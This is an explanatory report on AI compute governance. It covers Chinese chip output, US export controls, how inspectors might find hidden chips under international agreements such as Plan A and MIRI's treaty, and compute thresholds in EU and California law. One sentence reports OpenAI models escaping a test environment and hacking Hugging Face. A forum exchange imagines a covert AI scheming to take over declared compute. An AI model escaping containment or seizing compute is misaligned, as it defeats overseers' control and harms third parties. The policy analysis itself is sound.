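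High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit on Chinese production in 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign memory this year and then to depend on smuggled memory and on Chinese makers that are only starting to produce it in volume. The processors are also hard to make. Without ASML's EUV machines, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, has to make fine patterns through repeated exposures on older equipment. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, many of the large processors SMIC makes are also defective. This is probably why Huawei has switched to smaller dies.

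China's memory shortage should ease first. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028. By then, the weakness of each Huawei chip will be the bigger problem. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, it would make 12 to 18 million, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Chinese lithography machines that could replace ASML's will probably not arrive until after 2030, although CSIS reported that Huawei was aiming for volume production with its own EUV technology by 2027. Huawei also plans to stack processor layers, but not in its AI chips before 2030.

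Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on the company's Ascend chips. Epoch AI used satellite images to identify buildings with working cooling towers, estimated their power use from the cooling equipment, and combined this with company disclosures about the chips. It estimated that in August 2026 the site had about 81,000 H100-equivalents and drew 170 megawatts. Its computing capacity was about 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

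### The American rules at the end of 2026

If China can't make enough chips, the most direct relief would come from the United States selling it more. In December 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, the best chip in Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, put this into a rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) says it will review license applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case.

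To export H200 chips to China, the seller has to show that the exports won't reduce the supply available to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the US has tested the chips (Nextgov, *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200*, 2026). Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* also reports a ban on military use, a cap at half the number of chips sold in the United States, and a payment of up to 25% of the revenue to the US government. Nvidia still can't sell China chips from its current generation, Blackwell.

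Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that only a very small quantity of the approved H200 chips had reached China. Much of the delay was on the Chinese side. Beijing began to admit limited numbers in August, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. US licenses allowed each approved company up to 100,000 chips, but it had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

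Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter, about 2% of the revenue it had forecast for the period. By November it had stopped shipping them (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). Nvidia's latest forecast includes no data-centre revenue from China (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

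House records covering December 2025 to May 2026 list more than 879,000 AI chips as approved for China but not shipped (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). If most of these were H200-class chips, which have about the same arithmetic power as H100s, delivering them all would have given China roughly as much compute as Huawei's entire output for 2026, which Epoch AI puts at 880,000 H100-equivalents.

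At the end of 2026, the legal route is formally open but almost unused. American rules alone no longer explain the shortage, because Beijing is also choosing to protect its own chip industry. A forecast that the shortage will last until 2030 therefore assumes both that China will keep this policy and that the United States won't sell it better chips.

Congress has tried to tighten the controls. A House committee voted 42–2 for a bill on the licensing of chip exports, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026), but the White House opposed it. Chinese companies can still legally rent chips overseas, because the US withdrew a rule in May 2025 that would have restricted this, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs*. In January 2026 the House voted 369–22 for a bill to close this gap, but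 the Senate had not passed it by May. That bill would probably make more difference than any other rule under discussion, because rented chips provide about a third of China's total capacity and foreign governments can still cut off access to them, unlike chips already in China.

### Do the controls still bind?

The best evidence that export controls keep China short of chips is the difference in output. Huawei will make less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much newly made compute as China in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

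Chinese developers also behave as if they are short of chips. When the AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes such problems partly to unstable and poorly documented software. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says that executives at leading Chinese laboratories describe the lack of compute as one of their main constraints. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and lobbies for tighter controls, but the executives have little obvious reason to exaggerate a weakness to their customers and investors.

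The case against the controls starts with China's AI models. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares China with the G7 and its partners at each layer of the industry. It rates the Western side as dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing, China as ahead in energy, and the two as level in AI models. A critic can reasonably ask what four years of export bans have achieved if China is level in the models they were supposed to hold back.

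Critics also argue that the bans created a protected market for Nvidia's Chinese rivals. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a forecast that Chinese suppliers would take about half of China's high-end market in 2026. Another forecast is that Nvidia's share will fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in the coming years. In the long run, more revenue and more demanding customers should help Huawei improve its chips and software.

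This second argument is weaker than it looks. China was spending heavily on its chip industry before the bans, and Beijing has itself been keeping Nvidia out. Huawei's sales are still limited by how many chips it can make, not by demand. Chinese chipmakers could also hold a large share of their home market while supplying a very small share of the world's compute.

The argument based on model quality is stronger, but it doesn't show that the controls do nothing. A country with a model nearly as good as the best may still be unable to run it for as many users or train the next one as soon.

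### What the shortage still prevents

It is too late for compute controls to keep China from having any capable models. At the efficiency assumed earlier for GPT-4, a site with Horinger's capacity could repeat that training run in about ten days, or in a month if Huawei's chips achieved only a third of that efficiency. Chinese companies have also started doing such runs. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips. Even if that claim is false, China already has enough Nvidia hardware to train models of this kind, and new export rules can't take it away. If a dangerous capability needs no more compute than today's good models, export controls on China will give defenders no extra time.

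Whether China has reached parity at the frontier is harder to judge. Goujon and colleagues think it has, while Anthropic puts the leading American systems at least several months ahead. Either way, the gap is small. The waiting-time formula predicts a delay of 1.3 to 2.1 years for a state with a tenth of the chips it needs, and China seems to have done better than that. One reason is that the national totals exaggerate any one laboratory's disadvantage. CSIS argues that China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to keep up, and that it could already match the largest American clusters of the time, which had 100,000 chips. Chinese companies can also learn from published methods and train on the outputs of American models.

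CSIS expects that a mixture of smuggled, stockpiled and home-made chips will no longer be enough once a single training run needs millions of chips, which it thinks could happen by 2030. That seems right for the next two years or so, since Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028. But in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes more than 12 million in a single year, and China could then supply a run of that size. The best guess is that controls can keep China somewhat behind the frontier until about 2029 or 2030, with the years after that too uncertain to say much about.

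In the meantime, the size of the US lead depends on enforcement. Anthropic thinks the US could have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stopped smuggling, overseas access and the copying of US models. That is an optimistic forecast from an interested party, and it requires several things to go right at once. Unlimited sales of H200s could close most of the remaining gap in a year or two.

Export controls still matter most for mass deployment, which means running AI for a whole economy, an army or a very large number of automated researchers. A government can gather its chips for one training run, but serving a whole country takes many more chips in total, and China is furthest behind on that total. Nvidia's output for 2026 is about 23 million H100-equivalents, most of which will go to buyers outside China. According to Epoch AI's import records, 72% of all AI compute since 2022 has ended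 up in the United States and about 10% in China.

Counting chips in H100-equivalents understates China's capacity to run models. The unit measures arithmetic speed, which matters most for training, but the speed of a running model often depends on how fast the chip can read from memory. An H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, yet ChinaTalk considers it arguably better at running models. If each H20 counted as one H100, China's legal imports would rise from 460,000 H100-equivalents to about 1.7 million. Huawei has also designed a chip with cheaper, more plentiful memory for the part of running a model that needs less bandwidth. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese-made chips already run popular models.

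Even so, Epoch AI finds that Huawei's output of chips with domestic memory would be only 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028, measured by memory bandwidth. China can already offer AI to many people, so the controls will not stop working on a single date. They limit how much AI China can run, probably into the early 2030s, and the limit loosens as Chinese memory production grows.

### Middle powers

If every supplier refused to sell advanced chips to middle powers such as Saudi Arabia, Brazil or Poland, these countries would have fewer ways than China to get around the ban, and it might last for decades. Most middle powers can still buy the chips for now.

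A US rule issued in January 2025 and described in Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) would have put most countries in a second tier and capped each one's imports at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027. A country that adopted US chip controls could have received up to twice that. American cloud companies with government approval could have built data centres in these countries without counting against the national caps, though the companies faced limits of their own. The US withdrew the rule in May 2025, before the caps had any effect.

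Even under the cap, these countries could have trained a capable model. With 50,000 H100s, a government could repeat the GPT-4 run in about sixteen days. But the cap would have kept them from the frontier, since 50,000 H100s is less than a twentieth of Colossus 2's capacity, and it would have limited large-scale use to whatever the approved American companies chose to provide.

Controls on middle powers end when the supplier changes its policy, and technical progress in the importing country has little to do with it. Suppliers have commercial reasons to keep selling. Middle powers also affect how long the controls on China last, because much of the computing capacity that Chinese companies rent is in Southeast Asia. A government that wants to keep China short of compute has to get the host countries to cooperate, or attach conditions to the chips it sells them.

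## How much computing power could a state hide under an agreement?

An export ban is a limit that one country imposes on another. Under an international agreement, the states that own the chips limit themselves, and the worry is that one of them might cheat by keeping some chips undeclared and using them for a covert project, which is AI development hidden from the other parties. The agreement stops working against that state once its undeclared chips are enough to produce the AI that the agreement bans.

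MIRI's proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would hold AI development well below today's frontier. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the amount used to train GPT-4, and require monitoring of any set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in mid-2025. Plan A, a proposal that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would instead let AI advance under joint American and Chinese supervision. Under either scheme, inspectors would have to find nearly all the chips.

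### How inspectors would look for hidden chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the inspectors' work into three jobs: watching the declared chips, following each new chip from the factory into a monitored building, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. The first two should stay feasible even if an agreement covers quite small clusters, because few factories can make the chips and inspectors can cut the power to a monitored site as a last resort. Finding undeclared chips gets much harder as the clusters get smaller. But if inspectors can track every new chip, they only have to search for undeclared chips made before the agreement began.

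Inspectors first add up the chips that factories have made and subtract those whose owners they can identify from sales records. The remainder is a rough upper limit on what a state could be hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten did this with Epoch AI's public data. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Another 1.1 million were in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to small known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

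That is about 5% of the total. Governments should be able to do better, since they could demand customer records that Epoch AI has never seen. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the chips to particular data centres, though it was looking only for large ones.

MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also recommends following chips rather than searching for buildings, because a state that already had the chips could probably hide any single cluster of 5,000 chips. Searching for buildings works better for big sites. A large data centre has cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size, and satellites can photograph that equipment without the host's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, in a test, a program for identifying data centres in satellite images found every site that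 drew more than 10 megawatts, roughly the demand of 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. This is a single study based on public images, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Satellite images can also help check what owners declare. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Tennessee, with the companies' announcements and found that they didn't always match.

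Electricity records are less informative. A utility can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads, and an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw that much. A site drawing 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s, looks like any of several million ordinary commercial customers. Inspectors would also need the local utility's help, which a cheating government could block.

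Informants can expose a site that looks unremarkable from outside. Several of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include protections for whistleblowers, interviews with staff or tracking of where leading AI researchers work. A larger project needs more builders, engineers and suppliers, so more people could reveal it.

The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's overall assessment for a single site.

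| H100-equivalents at the site | Approximate power | If nobody tries to hide it | If a state tries to hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Inspectors would find it | Difficult to hide, but possible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Inspectors would probably find it | Inspectors could well miss it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Much harder to find | Physical searches would probably miss it |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost no outward sign | Physical searches would probably miss it |

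MIRI's treaty proposal similarly concludes that sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that inspectors could locate the large data centres within days or weeks. It calls a secret project on undeclared chips a significant challenge. A limit of 16 H100s is far below anything in the table, so inspectors would have to rely almost entirely on sales records and informants to enforce it.

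### Plan A's estimate of the hidden stock

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development runs out of control. The group released its successor, *AI 2040: Plan A*, on 9 July 2026 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Plan A presents its recommendations as a year-by-year story. In it, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side can inspect. AI then advances under supervision until the mid-2030s, when both countries pause at roughly the level of top human experts, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

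According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview about the plan with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, about 99% of the compute that matters for AI sits in large data centres that a government could declare. The first round of monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion. The project team gives the plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

A supplement to the plan estimates with 80% confidence that China would manage to hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips one year before the deal, that it does so competently, and that the United States is competent at looking for them.

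*Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026), a summary by a blogger who wrote parts of the plan, simplifies this to inspectors locating 98.5% of existing chips and missing 1.5%. The 1.5% is just above the top of the supplement's range, so it is closer to a bad case than to the best guess. Alexander also says that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's own chips were under inspection. This doesn't follow from the supplement, whose percentages are shares of the world's compute. If China held a tenth of the world's chips and hid 1.4% of the world's total, it would have hidden 14% of its own.

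The scenario's median estimate of the hidden stock is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, but the branch that follows a Chinese covert project assumes about 500,000. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the range of 0.1% to 1.4% comes to between 200,000 and 2.8 million. Both figures fall inside that range, at 0.75% and 0.25% of the world's stock. The 1.5 million is what China could divert, without allowing for the chance that someone later finds the project. The 500,000 is an assumption for one branch of the story, so anyone planning an agreement should use the higher number.

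A researcher at MIRI has guessed that a state could hide between 10,000 and 500,000. This range is much lower than Plan A's, perhaps mostly because the two estimates are for different dates. Applied to today's stock of about 20 million, Plan A's percentages give 20,000 to 280,000, which is within the MIRI range.

The percentages may still be too low. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips already smuggled into China is about 3% of today's world stock. The same chips would be only a third of a percent of a stock of 200 million by 2029, but a share that low depends on the world's stock growing tenfold by then and on smuggling growing much more slowly.

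### What a state could do with the hidden chips

Suppose that each hidden chip performs 10^15 operations a second at its peak and achieves 40% of that during training. Then 500,000 chips perform

500,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^20 useful operations a second.

A training run of 10^26 operations, five times the size of GPT-4's, would take them 500,000 seconds, or about six days. With 10,000 chips, it would take about 290 days. The table extends the calculation to other numbers of chips. In Plan A's version of 2029, openly declared projects use 100 million H100-equivalents for AI research, half the world's stock, and the last row shows the result for that number.

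| Chips | 10^24 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^28 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 500,000 | 83 minutes | 6 days | 1.6 years |
| 1.5 million | 28 minutes | 2 days | 6 months |
| 100 million (declared) | 25 seconds | 42 minutes | 3 days |

These times assume that all the chips can work on one run, which is optimistic for chips scattered over many small sites. Even so, an agreement can't stop a determined great power from reproducing known models. The smallest stock in the table could exceed MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in three days.

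The declared projects' lead over a covert one protects the other parties. In Plan A, the declared projects have 200 times as many chips as a covert project with 500,000, and they keep advancing until the pause, so a covert project that repeats last year's model gains very little. Under MIRI's treaty, nobody is openly advancing, so a covert project has caught up once it matches the models that already exist.

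In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader proposed dismantling the chip industry, including its factories and lithography machines, so that everyone would be 10 to 20 years from cutting-edge AI if an agreement broke down. One author thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a long shutdown could help a covert project catch up. A covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage under Plan A. In a long shutdown, it might improve its algorithms by a factor of 10 or 100 during the 2030s and be close to automating AI research by 2040, with no declared project ahead of it.

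The reader replied that a secret AI would have fewer resources in a world without large data centres and robots, whereas in Plan A it could scheme to take over the enormous stock of declared chips. The reader also understood that most AI chips fail after about five years of use, in which case a long covert project would need replacements it couldn't buy. The author's argument seems stronger on who would develop a dangerous system first, and the reader's on how much damage that system could do afterwards.

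MIRI's proposal accounts for better algorithms by having a technical body review which sets of chips need monitoring and change the definition when necessary. But it also acknowledges that gathering chips into monitored sites gets harder as the permitted quantity shrinks. Every improvement in algorithms would therefore require inspectors to look for smaller clusters, which are harder to find.

### Would a covert project really need a decade?

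According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculates that a covert project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so fast that their owner gains a decisive advantage. One reader worked out that this happens in about 2043 or 2044 in the branch about China. The reader could not see why it would take so long, especially since Plan A requires laboratories to publish their research. The agreement takes full effect in 2030, and superintelligence arrives in 2031 in the version of the story where everyone races.

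An author answered that compute drives progress and that the covert project has only 500,000 H100-equivalents in a world with 200 million.

The waiting-time formula gives a rough check on this. Suppose the last step to an intelligence explosion needs all 100 million chips that the declared projects use for research. A covert project with 500,000 chips has a two-hundredth of that. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year, it must wait ln(200)/ln(3), or 4.8 years. At a factor of 6, the wait is 3 years. With 1.5 million chips, the waits fall to 3.8 and 2.3 years. A project with 500,000 chips would wait at least a decade only if the algorithms available to it improved by no more than a factor of 1.7 a year, which is slower than any of the recent estimates for language models.

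This calculation is crude, since nobody knows how much compute the last step would take. But it suggests that a shortage of chips won't hold a covert project back for ten years unless algorithmic progress also slows.

Under Plan A, most progress is meant to come from adding chips, because published algorithms reach covert projects and chips do not. Algorithmic progress is meant to slow because regulators ban methods that look dangerous and companies have less reason to invest in research that their competitors can read for free. According to a commenter who had interviewed one of Plan A's authors, the author accepted that most of this slowing has to come from regulation and that transparency alone might not be enough.

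The effect of regulation is uncertain. The reader who wanted to dismantle the chip industry expected disputes between national regulators and slow agencies, and doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than half. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year, halving the pace lowers that factor to about 1.7, which gives a wait of nearly ten years. If they improve by a factor of 6, halving the pace lowers it to about 2.4, and the wait is about six years. A decade is therefore possible only if the lower estimates of algorithmic progress are right and the regulators do their job. Three to ten years seems a more reasonable range.

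Another reader thought Plan A should restrict publication, because somebody might discover an algorithm so efficient that it needed only modest hardware. An author was open to this but worried that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. Secrecy would also do little to constrain the great powers. Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of the algorithm and could run it on hidden chips.

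The starting date also matters. The authors think the prospects for countering covert projects are very good if the agreement begins about a year before AI can take over the coding at leading laboratories, and much worse if it begins afterwards. In their scenario, the infrastructure is ready in 2030, but Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that his median date for full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. If he is right, an agreement on the scenario's timetable would start late, and a cheating state could already have a copy of a model that does most of its research. A state that expected the agreement several years ahead would also have more than one year to divert chips.

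Such a model could also help a covert project improve its algorithms. With 500,000 chips, the project could run 500 experiments at once, each of the size that Barnett's trend implies for 2028, which is a serious research programme. The declared projects would still be the first to find any algorithm whose benefits appear only at a larger scale.

Plan A tries to keep the best research models out of covert projects. In Alexander's account, the models stay in guarded data centres whose outside connections are so slow that copying the weights out would take decades. A critical essay on the plan, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, notes that the models released to the public are supposed to be bad at AI research. These measures protect models trained after the agreement starts, but they don't stop a government from using copies it made earlier.

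### The chance of exposure

A covert project that takes years also has to stay secret that whole time. The authors expect that by 2040, lie detectors and better monitoring equipment will make both sides very confident that no covert project exists. The authors are less sure of detection without these tools, but still think inspectors would very likely discover a project of 500,000 H100-equivalents. Reliable lie detectors don't exist yet, and one author gives them about a two-thirds chance of appearing in a world like Plan A's.

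The reader who favoured dismantling the chip industry put the chance that spies would expose a covert project at over 70%. Nobody has data on this, but the chance would depend on how long the project ran. A 70% chance over ten years is equivalent to about 11% a year, if the risk is constant. At that rate, a project that needed three years would have a 30% chance of exposure. Faster algorithmic progress would therefore help a cheating state both by shortening the work and by giving informants less time to come forward.

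Exposure may also be less clear-cut than it sounds. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* compares Plan A with nuclear deterrence, where radar can detect a launch. Identifying a dangerous AI project would instead depend on the judgement of experts, who often disagree. The essay also criticises the plan for having no procedure for settling disputes between the two governments short of destroying each other's compute. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and considered even this loose arrangement a significant improvement on the present.

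### Military sites

Plan A's estimates assume that both countries open all their large data centres to inspection, but armed forces may well refuse. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think states could within a few years verify what large data centres do, but they see severe political barriers to verifying AI in weapons.

If a state refused to let inspectors into a military data centre with 100,000 H100s, satellites could still see the site, and chip records might show roughly how many chips had gone in. But inspectors couldn't tell from outside whether the chips were analysing radar images or training a forbidden model.

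Even a small exemption could matter more than all the chips a state managed to hide. If China held a tenth of the 200 million H100-equivalents that exist in 2029 in Plan A, it would have 20 million. Exempting 7.5% of them for military use would give it 1.5 million uninspected chips, as many as the median estimate for a diversion effort, and it wouldn't have to hide any of them. If the parties exempt military sites, they would need to cap the number of chips inside and track each one from the factory. The decade estimate would then apply only if the exempt and hidden chips together totaled about 500,000 or fewer.

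## What holds companies back, and when does it stop?

A state can keep inspectors out of its military data centres, but a company's own government can search its offices, fine it or order it to stop work. Companies also have suppliers who keep sales records, assets that a court can seize, and customers they don't want to lose. Most large clusters of AI chips belong to companies, so laws that bind companies apply to most of the world's compute.

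Governments have so far used little of this power. The main AI laws in force at the end of 2026 let a company train a model of any size if it meets duties such as assessing and reporting the risks. Price is the main barrier that keeps other companies from training a frontier model. How long compute controls can hold companies back therefore depends on what governments add to these laws before the price falls.

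### Where a government can reach a company

A government can impose conditions when a company buys chips, rents them, runs a data centre, trains a model or puts a model on the market.

Because so few firms make advanced chips, a government could tell Nvidia to sell only to buyers who accept audits. In practice, American and European companies can buy as many chips as they can pay for.

Smaller developers often rent chips, and then the cloud provider is best placed to know what they are doing. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) discusses a proposal for cloud providers to secure the hardware, keep records, verify what customers report and enforce the rules. A California bill, *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would have made operators of computing clusters adopt written procedures for any customer who used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, but Governor Gavin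 Newsom vetoed it.

Customer checks suit training better than everyday use, because a training run is a long job for a large customer, while running a model involves many small requests, often sent by software. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) consider three ways for cloud providers to detect misuse: verifying who customers are, scanning the content of some customers' requests, and looking for unusual bursts of computing. They think the methods are most promising in combination. For example, a burst of computing and a scanner warning might together justify opening a customer's logs.

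There are serious obstacles. Critics consider identity checks incompatible with privacy rules, providers can't easily see what customers do on rented hardware, and a malicious search for software flaws may not use enough compute to stand out. (Most of the team works at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells cloud computing, but these difficulties seem real enough.)

Customer checks add little for the largest developers. OpenAI's cloud providers already know who it is, and Google would be checking itself because it runs its own cloud.

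A company can hardly hide a large data centre from its own government, because construction requires builders, permits and a grid connection. It is harder for the government to find out what the chips inside are calculating. Regulators rely on figures that companies report, and Ansari's survey of hardware controls found that none of the three jurisdictions it compared had an independent technical way to check them.

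Rules on selling a model reach furthest, since they can bind a developer with no offices in the country. The EU AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A company might instead keep its strongest model in-house, for example to automate its own research. Ansari reports that the Act also applies to internal use, with narrow exceptions, but that the duties for such use remain undeveloped.

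### What the laws require at 10^25 and 10^26 operations

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. At the efficiency assumed earlier for GPT-4, a company with 10,000 H100s would exceed that threshold in about 39 days.

California's law, SB 53, sets a compute threshold ten times higher than the European one and adds a revenue test. According to National Law Review, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. GPT-4, at 2 × 10^25 operations, would exceed the European threshold but not the Californian one.

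| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Duties from compute alone | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model |
| Extra duties for large companies | None | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks; report on risks from using models internally |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

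Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale in Europe and fine the developer. A company with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million. The Californian maximum, reported in Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, would matter little to such a company unless it committed many violations.

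SB 53 also sets no safety standard. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, developers only have to describe whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends this approach as a way to gather evidence for later laws while giving officials the power to check what companies say. New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

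In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the Californian law, SB 53, did not cover the incident.

### Why a compute line wears out

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of them had set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Most of a leading developer's models that year therefore fell below the compute threshold in California's definition of a frontier model.

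The disclosure leaves some doubt about the largest models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, relays a clarification that the figure includes post-training, so it doesn't omit a large stage of training. But another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods have since become about three times as efficient. If so, a developer could now train an equally capable model with roughly 10^26 operations, which is California's threshold.

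If Anthropic has trained even one model above 10^26 operations, it is still a frontier developer under SB 53 and must have a plan for catastrophic risks. But it would not have to publish the law's transparency report for models below that threshold. SB 53 would not apply at all to a competitor that kept every model below the threshold, however large its revenue.

The European threshold of 10^25 operations should last only a little longer. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 to 6 a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take fewer than 10^25 in 1.3 to 2.1 years.

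At the same time, a fixed compute threshold covers more companies over time. According to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), better computing technology and continued investment could bring more developers within the scope of SB 53. A threshold can therefore burden firms that are nowhere near the frontier while missing models that would have been at the frontier when legislators set it.

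This makes it hard to choose a threshold. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, opposes a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that this is about a hundredth of what leading models use and could impose costs on smaller developers. His concern about smaller developers is reasonable, but raising the threshold to 10^27 to spare them would also exempt most of the Claude models released in 2026, which come from a leading company. Proposals for international agreements don't agree on a threshold either. Koopmanschap and Barten found four that would ban training above a set amount of compute, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

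### Other ways to stay below the line

Developers can also often improve a trained model's results by letting it reason for longer, or attempt a problem many times and compare its answers. Ansari gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if the model uses more computing at run time. The smaller training run would be well below both legal thresholds, and neither law counts the computing done after training.

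Some evidence supports this kind of substitution. Goemans and colleagues cite a model with only 4 billion weights that matched o3-mini, a larger OpenAI reasoning model, after researchers had it combine many attempts at each problem. They stress that the substitution works only within limits. It also makes every use more expensive, so it probably suits a few valuable tasks better than a service for millions of customers.

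A company can also start from an existing model, including one whose weights someone else has published, and train it further or build a larger model from it. Legislators can partly prevent this. MIRI's proposed treaty, for example, sets a separate limit of 10^23 operations for post-training.

Giving a model better tools requires no extra training. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, a language model equipped with a code browser and a debugger, was the first AI agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. Goemans and colleagues point out that once a method for building such a system is known, it spreads freely.

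Training compute still matters, though. Goemans and colleagues accept that many of the most impressive systems were built on models at or near the frontier. A compute threshold is still a good way to decide which models to examine more closely, and Ansari recommends keeping it for that purpose. But falling below the threshold is poor evidence that a model is safe enough to ignore.

### What the law can use instead

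When a compute threshold stops working against companies, a legislature can write a different rule. New laws wouldn't restrain a foreign great power, which makes its own, or a terrorist cell, which ignores them, so a government can extend the period of control by statute only for companies.

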